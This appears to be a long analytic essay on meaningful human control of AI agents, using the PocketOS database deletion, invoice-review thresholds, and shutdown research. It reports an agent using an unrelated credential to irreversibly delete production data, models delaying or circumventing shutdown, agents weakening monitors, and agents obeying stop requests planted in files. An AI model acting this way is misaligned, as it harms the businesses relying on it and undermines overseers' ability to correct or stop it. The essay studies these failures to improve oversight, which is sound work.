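2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
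3. It looked for a token that would let it do this, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It used the token to send a deletion command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control Railway's services.

The volume contained the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that he was at his computer at the time and then started getting texts because systems were going down.

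The next day, a Saturday, rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports for ABC News that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered. Railway's chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch.

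PocketOS had chosen the agent, the staging task and the hosting company. It had also left the token in a file the agent could read. To prevent accidents, it relied on written rules for the agent, some from Cursor and some its own, which forbade guessing and forbade certain destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

Crane did not know that the token could delete production data. He had created it to add and remove web domains, and says he would never have stored it if he had known. He also seems not to have realised that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, which he describes as buried in Railway's documentation.

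Railway had also made some of the relevant choices. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab describes code that could delete a volume immediately or with a delay, depending on the request, so Railway had built a safer method but had not applied it everywhere. Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site. These survived, although the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer.

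Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane says that nobody could limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but admits that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because apart from a system for third-party apps, the types Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works but not what it can do there. Even if Crane had picked the narrowest type, a token for managing the live system's domains might therefore have been able to delete that system's data.

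### What the three accounts imply

PocketOS could have prevented or greatly reduced the weekend's disruption by storing the token where the agent couldn't read it, or by keeping a recent backup with another company. Railway could have done the same by applying its 48-hour delay to the API. If the agent would not have found another token, a different choice by either company would have been enough, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

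PocketOS thus had control on the looser version of the counterfactual account. By Himmelreich's stricter test, it did not control the deletion, because if it had given the agent the same task and files a hundred times, many of the runs would probably have ended harmlessly. It did strictly control whether the agent could use that token to delete the live database, since this was possible exactly when the token was within the agent's reach.

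On the reasons-responsive account, the important question is what produced the deletion. The agent responded to a proximal reason, getting the staging task working again, but failed to act on a more distal one, keeping customers' records safe. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It produced this explanation after the event, so the explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. But such a mistake is plausible, since Aquino reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production.

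If the agent did make that guess, it may have taken the importance of production data into account but been wrong about where the data was. Even so, it used a token meant for something else to delete a volume nobody had asked it to delete. One of the rules it quoted afterwards prohibits destructive *git* commands, which affect stored versions of code, unless the user requests them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the agent did not break the letter of this rule, but a careful employee would have seen that the reason for the rule applies even more strongly to a database.

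PocketOS therefore lacked guidance control over the deletion, because the process that caused it did not respond to PocketOS's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would count the staff, the token and Railway's API as parts of the system, but this larger system did not respond to those reasons either, since someone with the token could delete a company's records as easily as change a web address.

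The tracing account depends on what Crane could have foreseen when he let an agent work where it could read the token. Similar accidents had already been reported. Nine months before the PocketOS deletion, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the software company Replit wiped a live database during a freeze on changes, despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. About five weeks before the deletion, Fortune (2026) reported that an engineer's coding agent destroyed a live website and its database after a setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to misidentify what was safe to delete.

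In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had also warned of an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model used computers, though not enough to affect its decision to deploy the model. By mid-April, The American Bazaar had described one case in which the model used a GitHub token that was not its own and another in which it used a Slack token to reach systems it was not meant to access.

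Crane could have foreseen that an agent might use a credential it found or destroy live data despite its instructions, even if he may not have been able to foresee that a token for managing domains could be used to delete his database. Either risk was reason enough to take precautions, such as moving credentials out of the agent's reach or keeping a separate backup. We can therefore trace the disruption to PocketOS's earlier choices, although not knowing what the token could do is a partial excuse. Railway has less of an excuse, because it had decided what its tokens could do and which deletions customers could undo.

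A deployer that made the same choices today would have less excuse than Crane did. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

The accounts disagree about PocketOS because they depend on different facts. Suppose Railway had assured Crane in writing that the token could only change domains, and no agent had ever misused a credential or destroyed live data. Moving the token would still have prevented the deletion, and the agent would still have ignored the same reasons, so only the tracing verdict would change. Suppose instead that the agent had stopped and asked Crane about the mismatch. PocketOS would then have had guidance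 control over the agent's actions, even though the token was still within reach and the live database was just as exposed.

### Control by prior restriction

Crane was at his computer during the deletion, but this made no difference. Any control PocketOS had came from decisions it had already made. Wood defends this kind of control even for weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch.

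Wood begins with a weapon's physical limits. A weapon that carries a single grenade can't bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Deployers can also choose where and when the weapon operates. If an anti-tank weapon can't tell tanks from bulldozers, deployers can keep it away from building sites, or use it in farming areas only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. They can also narrow what counts as a target, for instance by requiring several sensors to agree. Each restriction rules out some unwanted outcomes, and Wood thinks that with enough restrictions the weapon extends its user's will.

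Wood uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood holds that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop. If it required contact throughout an attack, even long-range artillery would be objectionable. People in the policy loop control the process they start rather than its outcomes, which nobody fully controls.

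Wood also rejects the idea that a system must track its user's moral reasons for the user to control it. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72°F on a day when a colleague with a medical condition that makes a cold room dangerous will visit. The thermostat can't respond to this reason. Wood thinks he still controls the thermostat and has simply neglected his duty to his colleague.

The example is convincing partly because a thermostat can only heat or cool a room, so its owner doesn't need it to understand reasons. PocketOS's agent could run commands, search files and use whatever credentials it found, so the outcome depended much more on how it chose among its options. Prior restriction and reasons-responsiveness can partly substitute for each other, so a deployer who limits what an agent can do has less need for it to respond to reasons.

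Wood adds that deployers must be competent, meaning that they know a system well enough to foresee what it will do and restrict it accordingly. He says someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control over it but uses that control negligently. Unlike the shooter, who knows what a gun does, Crane did not know what the token could do. PocketOS wrongly believed it had confined its agent to staging, so by Wood's standard it probably lacked meaningful control over the deletion.

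Open-ended environments pose a more general problem for limits set in advance. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue that limits on a weapon are rarely enough by themselves. These limits rest on assumptions that can become false after launch. For example, a house may be a lawful target while enemy soldiers use it, but not after they leave. The assumptions are safer for warships and incoming missiles, which are military by nature.

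Boulanin and colleagues therefore recommend combining limits on the weapon with control over its surroundings and human supervision. They think supervision is necessary in all but the most static and predictable environments. One example they give of what can go wrong without it is landmines, which nobody can supervise. Armies put up fences and warning signs instead, but these did not protect civilians well enough, and a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

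Miller (2025) regards control as a matter of degree and holds that unpredictability can reduce it without eliminating it. Whether the remaining control is acceptable depends, in his view, on factors such as the weapon's range and firepower, how close civilians are, and whether the weapon learns during its mission. He contrasts war with chess, which has a fixed board, known pieces and precise rules. He still concludes that weapons should be illegal if no human can intervene.

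Some deployers can control an agent's environment much more tightly than an army can control a battlefield. A wholesaler, for example, could give its agent access to only one bank account, a fixed list of suppliers and a folder of invoices. Setting such limits is harder for a software company whose agent needs to read many files and run commands that nobody can list in advance.

An agent can also gain new powers while it works. PocketOS's agent found a token that let it do something its deployer had thought impossible, whereas Wood's weapon can't pick up a second grenade on the way to its target. Wood's argument excludes weapons that learn in the field, because it assumes that people keep ultimate control over a weapon's program. Finding a token isn't learning in this sense, since the model doesn't change. But it creates a similar problem, because the agent can then act outside the limits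 its deployer set.

This problem grows as tasks get longer. Boulanin and colleagues note that a weapon generally becomes less predictable the longer it operates, because its environment changes. An agent on a longer task may also search more of its environment. If each file independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a usable credential, an agent that opens 50 files has about a 5% chance of finding at least one, and an agent that opens 1,000 has about a 63% chance.

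Some restrictions work even if nobody predicts how an agent will get around the others. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its API so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours. This protects customers' data from deletion whichever token an agent finds and whatever its reason for using it. It doesn't protect against other harms, such as an agent emailing customer records to a stranger.

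## Setting thresholds for human review

A threshold is a preset value above which an agent must ask a person before it acts, like the wholesaler's €500 limit. Moving the limit changes how many payments go out without review, and so how many wrong ones the wholesaler should expect, but the wholesaler can't choose which payments will be wrong. A supplier whose payment went missing may doubt that this counts as control, because the supplier cares about that payment rather than the error rate.

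### What a threshold measures

A threshold sends the right cases to a person only if it is set on a quantity that rises and falls with the harm. Four types of threshold are common, and each typically misses a particular kind of case.

| Kind of threshold | Rule for the invoice agent | What the rule assumes | An error that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | A person approves every payment above €500 | Larger payments do more harm when they are wrong | A forged invoice for €480 |
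| Risk score | A person approves every payment that a fraud model scores above 7 out of 10 | The score rises with the real danger | A new kind of fraud that the model scores as safe |
| Uncertainty | The agent asks when it doubts that an invoice is valid | The agent has more doubts when it is wrong | An invoice that the agent confidently misreads |
| Novelty | A person approves the first payment to any new bank account | Trouble comes from unfamiliar cases | A second copy of a familiar invoice |

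Spending is easy to measure, and the payment software can enforce a limit on it without the agent's cooperation. The amount of a payment is a good guide to the wholesaler's own loss on it, but a per-payment limit misses harms with no monetary amount attached, such as a leaked price list, and harms that build up, as when hundreds of small valid payments use up the money for wages. A second limit on the night's total would prevent those small payments from using up the wage money. Anyone who knows the per-payment limit can stay below it, for instance by splitting a forged €900 invoice into two of €450.

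Risk scores can take more into account, but a single score may not mean much on its own. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million agent actions for risk from 1 to 10, but it warns that the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. A deployer who required human review of every action scored above 7 would pick out the riskiest actions but would not know from the scores how risky they are.

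Any threshold trades false alarms against missed dangers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for both. In auto mode, a second model checks the coding agent's riskier actions in place of a human. A quick first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first blocked, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises the share of overeager actions missed to 17%. The miss rates are imprecise because they come from only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

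Suppose a fraud check worked as well on invoices as that first stage does on code. Of the night's 400 payments, about four are wrong. The check would send about 37 payments to a person and leave an expected 0.26 errors unreviewed. The €500 limit sends 100 payments to a person and leaves about three errors unreviewed. The limit does worse because, if every payment has the same 1% chance of error, a payment's size doesn't help identify whether it is wrong. Unlike the fraud check, though, the limit guarantees that no single unreviewed payment exceeds €500.

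Uncertainty thresholds depend on the agent's ability to tell when it might be wrong. Some evidence suggests that agents can do this. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic cautions that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An uncertainty threshold also gives no protection against a forgery good enough that the agent has no reason to doubt it.

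A novelty threshold would catch many forged invoices, because fraudsters usually need the money to go to a new account. Auto mode has a rule of this type, which blocks the agent from sending data to a service the user never specified. Duplicate invoices are harder to catch with a novelty threshold, because they look just like ones the wholesaler has already paid.

Deployers can combine these thresholds and count how often the agent reaches them. For example, if auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands control back to the user. An agent that keeps trying blocked actions may be concerning even if each attempt looks minor.

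### Lowering the limit from €500 to €200

Suppose that 180 of the 300 unreviewed payments are for €200 or less. If the wholesaler lowers the limit to €200, a person must also approve the other 120.

| | €500 limit | €200 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Payments without review | 300 | 180 |
| Expected errors among them | 3 | 1.8 |
| Chance of at least one such error | About 95% | About 84% |
| Payments a person reviews | 100 | 220 |
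| Review time at two minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 7 hours 20 minutes |

The 84% comes from the same formula as the 95%, with 180 payments in place of 300:

1 − 0.99^180 ≈ 0.836.

The lower limit removes 40% of the expected unreviewed errors but more than doubles the review work. Reviewing takes 7 hours 20 minutes of an eight-hour night, so the wholesaler is almost back to steering the agent in real time. Even so, about five nights in six will include at least one unreviewed error. To get that chance below 5%, the wholesaler could leave at most five payments a night unreviewed.

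The lower limit looks better when measured in money. If the 120 newly reviewed payments average €350 and the 180 smaller ones average €100, the amount the wholesaler can expect to pay wrongly without review falls by 70%, from €600 a night to €180.

These figures assume that errors are independent and that the reviewer catches every error in the payments they check. Both assumptions can fail.

If the errors all fall on one night in 100, when every payment is wrong, lowering the limit doesn't make that night less likely. But a reviewer who spots the fault that night can stop the agent. Under the €500 limit, a payment comes up for review about every five minutes, and if large and small invoices arrive in random order, about three wrong payments go out before the first review. Under the €200 limit, about one does. When errors share a cause, a few reviews therefore provide most of the benefit,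 because any one of them can reveal the fault behind all the errors.

This works only if the fault affects large invoices too. If the agent misreads a form that only small suppliers billing €200 or less use, the reviewer won't see the problem under either limit. Checking a few small payments at random each night would help more than lowering the limit.

### How well people review

The assumption of perfect review is much less realistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on a coding task with the agent. Partway through each session, one of the usual permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command instead. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Adding the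 human reviewers to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If the wholesaler's reviewer did no better, catching 17% of errors in the first 50 payments and 5% after that, lowering the limit from €500 to €200 would achieve little. The reviewer would catch 0.17 errors a night instead of 0.11. The 120 extra reviews would take four hours a night and catch one more error about every 17 nights.

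The lower limit could even reduce the amount that review saves. With the small invoices mixed in, the reviewer reaches more of the large ones after tiring, so the chance of catching an error in a payment above €500 falls from 11% to about 8%. If those payments average €2,000, review saves €187 a night instead of about €220, even though the reviewer catches more errors. The wholesaler could avoid this by having the agent process its largest invoices first.

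A clerk who spends two minutes on each invoice would probably do better than testers approving commands in someone else's project. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it used the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. But its data on ordinary use suggest that the problem also occurs outside the experiment. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, which alone proves little because most requests are harmless. An invoice reviewer who approved everything would be right 99% of the time. Stronger evidence is that by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had set up rules letting the agent run almost any command without asking. People may remove a threshold that interrupts them too often.

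Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code submits for approval. One plan may be easier to assess than dozens of separate commands. But people can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger.

Anthropic's earlier study of how people use the agent is more encouraging about experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, though it acknowledges that they may also be giving the agent harder tasks. About 17% of interruptions happen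 because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with safety. This kind of supervision would also be of little use to a wholesaler whose staff are asleep, because only someone who is watching can interrupt.

Practice at reviewing may not make people better reviewers either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases when they have to step in. A clerk who used to settle invoices knows what a suspicious one looks like, but may lose some of that skill after a year of approving the agent's work, and a new employee may never acquire it.

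Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as evidence of success when they train or evaluate agents, tired reviewers reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Later agents may then produce more such summaries, making careful review even harder. They base this prediction on related research and do not report observing the whole loop.

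Some of their remedies would suit the wholesaler. It could plant known errors among the invoices and count how many the reviewer catches. The reviewer's 100 payments contain only about one real error a night, so planting five more would show much sooner whether the reviewer is paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer might use the results to judge its staff. The wholesaler could also rotate staff, enforce breaks, and let the reviewer check related invoices together.

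They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions, which requires keeping track of a whole plan as it unfolds. This argument is persuasive for coding agents but less so for invoices, where each payment is a fairly self-contained decision.

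### Control gaps

If no affordable threshold eliminates errors, the wholesaler has to decide how many it can accept. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think this is the right question because they see the real problem with autonomous machines as unacceptable risk rather than a shortage of people to blame.

Their later paper defines a control gap as a case where the causal control an agent has falls short of the moral control it ought to have or at least emulate. Moral control is close to Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. A machine that lacks moral control can still emulate it by behaving as if it responded to moral reasons.

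To explain how much control is enough, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare a drunk driver with a sober one. The drunk driver's impaired control exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. The sober driver is neither negligent nor reckless, but has an accident because, say, the sun is in her eyes. She is not to blame, and they conclude that her accident, however tragic, falls within the range of acceptable risk. A control gap can also be latent, as when a drunk driver happens to get home safely.

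The people who build, maintain and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps. They can give it more control or reduce the control it needs by making it less dangerous. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention software with hard-coded limits on the financial risks that employees can take, much like the wholesaler's limit. Human review would count as giving the system more control if the reviewer understands the agent well enough to correct it.

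Suppose the wholesaler may impose at most two wrong payments a night on its suppliers. The €500 limit then leaves a control gap every night, including the one night in twenty when all the unreviewed payments happen to be correct. With perfect review, the €200 limit closes the gap, because the expected number of errors is 1.8. With a reviewer like Anthropic's testers, about 3.8 errors a night get through at the same limit, so the gap remains. The wholesaler therefore can't tell from the limit alone whether it has done its duty.

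Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do not say how to find the acceptable level, though they suggest it may be stricter for machines than for people. Suppose everyone agreed on two errors a night. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) argue in *Responsibility Before Freedom* that an acceptable rate would still not settle who is responsible for a particular wrong. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average gets no "moral discount" when they do something wrong. By the same reasoning, a low error rate does not make a harm done by a machine a mere accident.

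Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply to these critics that making fewer mistakes than people isn't enough to make a machine acceptable, since the standard for machines can be higher. This corrects a possible misreading but doesn't answer the objection, which applies to any errors the standard allows, however strict it is.

They have a better reply. The employee in the example commits a moral wrong, which a good record doesn't excuse. In their view, the invoice agent can't commit moral wrongs, so the only possible wrongdoers are the people behind it. If those people kept the risk acceptably low, they are more like the sober driver than the employee. This seems right as far as blame is concerned.

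The control-gap view gives the wholesaler a standard to meet before it switches the agent on, but it leaves out what the wholesaler owes the supplier when a payment goes wrong anyway. It needs an addition like Kiener's view, on which the wholesaler would still have to answer for the particular payment even if its error rate was acceptable. The wholesaler may be unable to explain why its agent paid the wrong account. But it can explain why it set the limit at €500 and how it checked that its reviewers were paying attention, and a good answer to the supplier would cover both.

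### An error just below the limit

Suppose payments over €500 go to a person for review, and the agent pays the same €480 invoice twice. Neither payment is reviewed, though both would have been if the invoice had been for €520.

On the counterfactual account, the wholesaler strictly controlled whether anyone reviewed the payment, though not whether this error occurred. A €480 payment always goes out without review under a €500 limit and never does under a €400 limit. So the wholesaler controlled one fact about this particular payment, as well as the rate.

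How much that matters depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches every error, a €400 limit would have prevented the second payment, so on the looser version of the account the wholesaler controlled that error too. If the reviewer catches one error in ten, the payment would probably have been approved anyway. Some lower limit would have sent any unreviewed error to a person, so the fact that a €400 limit would have done so here doesn't show that €500 was a bad choice.

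On the reasons-responsive account, control depends on why the second payment went out. The reason against making it was that the wholesaler had already paid. That reason is equally strong for €480 and €520, but only the larger payment goes to a reviewer. This isn't necessarily a defect, since "large" is vague and choosing a figure is a reasonable way to make it precise. Below the limit, however, only the agent can respond to the reason. If the agent failed to register the duplicate, or registered it and paid anyway, the wholesaler lacked guidance control over the second payment. Above the limit, the reviewer gives the system another chance to respond, but only if the reviewer is attentive.

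On the tracing account, any responsibility the wholesaler bears goes back to the evening it chose the €500 limit. It could foresee then that about three unreviewed payments a night would be wrong, and that some of them would be close to the limit. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object to holding people responsible merely because they knew something might go wrong. A traveller who knows that muggings happen, and takes sensible precautions, is not responsible for being mugged. But the traveller risks only their own safety, while the wholesaler's choice also puts its suppliers at risk, which gives the wholesaler more reason to justify the limit.

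Whether the wholesaler deserves blame depends on how it chose the limit. It has a good defence if it tested its agent, worked out how many invoices its staff could check properly, and set the limit accordingly, but a much weaker one if it kept the software's default. The defence weakens over time. If errors or forgeries cluster between €450 and €500 in a month of logs, the wholesaler has a new reason to change the limit or add a check for duplicates.

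Suppose instead that the invoice is for €520, and a clerk approves the duplicate at five in the morning, as the 190th payment of the shift. The clerk could have refused it, and so had control on the looser counterfactual test, and the clerk's name is next to the mistake in the log. But the wholesaler decided that one person should check 220 invoices in a night. If it knew how quickly attention fades, we can trace the duplicate payment to that decision, just as we can trace the €480 error to its choice of limit.

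## Keeping the right and the power to stop the agent

Suppose the wholesaler's agent runs every night for a year and nobody ever stops it. The on-call employee could have stopped it on any night, and the wholesaler will probably say so if a supplier asks who was in control. The supplier may be unconvinced, because an unused power can seem as idle as that of Black in Frankfurt's example, who could have overruled Jones but never did. It also matters whether the wholesaler was actually able to stop the agent, since a company can have the right to do so without the ability.

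### The right and the power

A *shutdown right* is the authority to stop a system, and a *shutdown power* is the practical ability to stop it in time. The wholesaler has the right because it owns the bank account and the agent's settings. It still has the right while the on-call employee is asleep, but it may not have the power.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, is an extreme case. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, point out that Natanz had no connection to the wider internet, so the worm could not communicate with its operators once it was inside. The operators could not have called it off, whatever authority they had over it.

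People can also have the power without the right. A fraudster who steals the employee's password can stop the agent, and so can a cleaner who unplugs its machine by mistake. Sometimes nobody knows who has the right. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes law professor Jonathan Zittrain's worry that agents may end up like space junk, still running after everyone has forgotten who set them up and who has the authority to turn them off.

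The power to stop an agent requires five things:

1. Someone notices that something is wrong.
2. Someone with authority decides to stop the agent.
3. The command reaches everything the agent has set in motion.
4. The agent complies, or the command works without its compliance.
5. The agent halts in a state that does no further harm.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a case from the *New York Times* in which a user did not notice what his agent was doing. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He could presumably have stopped the agent at any point that night if he had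 been awake to read its messages.

Even when someone is awake, the decision to stop the agent can come too late. An employee who has to phone a manager for permission at three in the morning may wait for a second bad payment before calling.

The last three requirements are more technical. The agent may have scheduled transfers with the bank for six o'clock, and these will go out even if someone switches the agent off at five. Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that switching a system off may be ineffective if it has passed its work to other agents, and dangerous if it runs an electricity network. If an invoice agent stops after sending a payment but before recording it, the next agent to open the file may pay the invoice again.

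### Noticing takes longer than stopping

The agent makes 300 unreviewed payments in 480 minutes, or one every 1.6 minutes on average. If the employee takes 30 minutes to notice a problem and another 5 to stop the agent, the number of unreviewed payments that go out in the meantime is

(30 + 5) / 1.6 ≈ 22.

At up to €500 each, they could be worth nearly €11,000.

OpenAI can halt some of its own systems much faster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives a limit of 35 seconds for research workloads. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the 35 seconds run from the decision to intervene, and the system behind this limit covers jobs in which a model generates output for OpenAI's research, such as training and evaluating agents or processing data.

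According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a job needs permission each time it asks a model for more output. OpenAI's Control Room can withdraw that permission, but the job may continue for up to 35 seconds because a stored copy of the old permission can remain valid that long. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down the models it offers to customers, so a wholesaler that buys an agent from OpenAI can't assume the agent will stop within 35 seconds.

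Even if it did, the wholesaler would gain little.

| Time to notice | Time to stop the agent | Unreviewed payments in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | About 22 |
| 30 minutes | 35 seconds | About 19 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | About 9 |
| 10 minutes | 35 seconds | About 7 |

Halting in 35 seconds instead of five minutes prevents about 3 payments, but noticing the problem after 10 minutes instead of 30 prevents about 12. OpenAI also works on noticing problems, using models that check the reasoning and actions of models in training and can raise an alarm or pause a job themselves. This helps only while the monitoring works, and agents have sometimes weakened it.

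The wholesaler could also have its bank hold each payment for 40 minutes before it becomes final, so that the employee could still cancel all 22. Some harms happen before anyone can notice them. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, so even a halt after 35 seconds would have come too late, but a 48-hour period for undoing deletions would have left ample time to restore the data.

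If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers lose their permission to continue. A wholesaler whose employee might fall asleep could similarly have the agent's bank login expire every 30 minutes unless the employee renews it. If the employee fell asleep, the agent would stop after at most about 19 more unreviewed payments. But the agent would sometimes stop on nights when nothing was wrong, and the employee might start renewing the login out of habit, much as people approve an agent's requests without reading them.

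### Asking the agent to stop

A stop button can cut off the agent's access or send the agent a message. A message works only if the agent obeys it, and current agents usually do, but not always. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from an authorised operator.

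Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests during software repairs, 1.4% during recorded sessions with real developers, and 3.6% during command-line tasks. The highest rate was 11.7%, from the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine but still kept working. Kimi K3, for example, delayed one shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. When another request mentioned that the budget was running out, Kimi took this as a reason to hurry.

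The models did worse without the signature check in almost every comparison. In the command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5 complied with every request when it could check signatures, but failed to comply with 23% when it couldn't. Stopping too readily is also a problem. Biyani and colleagues hid 32 unauthorised stop requests in files that the agents had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them, and Fable 5 for only one. A model that stops for anybody gives the power to stop it to people who don't have the right to. A fraudster could hide a stop request in an invoice, perhaps to delay a rival's payment.

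In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) warns against reading too much into tests like these. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three older models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around a shutdown script 88% to 95% of the time to finish a list of maths problems. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then explained to three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared.

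Thorstad mainly asks whether such results support predictions of an existential catastrophe, and he thinks they offer little support. For a wholesaler, the same results are a good reason to word its stop command carefully and test it, and a better reason not to rely on a message. An employee who can revoke the bank login doesn't need the agent to comply, although scheduled transfers may still go out.

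### The off-switch game

Long before researchers could test agents like these, they asked when a machine would let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is trying to do what is best for a human but may not know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

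Suppose the robot is the invoice agent. If an invoice is genuine, paying it is worth €100 to the wholesaler, and if it is forged, paying it costs €500. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the invoice is genuine. Paying at once has an expected value of

0.9 × €100 − 0.1 × €500 = €40.

If the agent switches itself off, the payoff is €0. If it waits for an employee who always decides correctly, only a good payment goes out, so waiting is worth 0.9 × €100 = €90. The agent does €50 better by leaving the decision to the employee.

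Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and that it strictly gains if it is unsure whether its action would be good or bad. It gains because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. A robot that is certain what the human wants gains nothing from this information, and any human mistake would make the result worse, so waiting is as good as acting only if the human is perfectly rational. One of their examples is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor.

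Careless supervision gives the agent less reason to submit to it, and the kind of mistake the employee makes matters too. If the employee makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the invoice is genuine or forged, waiting is worth €90 − €140*e*, which falls below €40 once *e* exceeds about 36%. If the employee instead approves every genuine invoice and catches 13.6% of forged ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, waiting is worth €46.80. The agent then gains €6.80 by asking, so asking is no longer worthwhile if the delay costs the wholesaler €7.

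Later work made the result look less robust. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the robot information that the human lacks. Even a robot helping a perfectly rational human then sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. For example, the invoice agent might have information that a supplier will cancel an order unless the money arrives tonight, while the employee sees only an unusual payment. Letting the robot and the human exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot defer less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

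Elliott Thornley took a different approach in 2024, which Thorstad describes. Thornley considers an agent that can make someone more or less likely to press its shutdown button, or leave the button alone. He proves that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this assumption. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks.

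In the off-switch game, the human may have every right to stop the robot, but the robot can disable the switch. The human's power to stop it therefore depends on what the robot believes and wants, and on how good it thinks the human's judgment is. Nothing guarantees that a trained language model will weigh these things as the robot does, and Kimi's reason for carrying on was that it had work to submit.

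### Obedience, vigilance and caution

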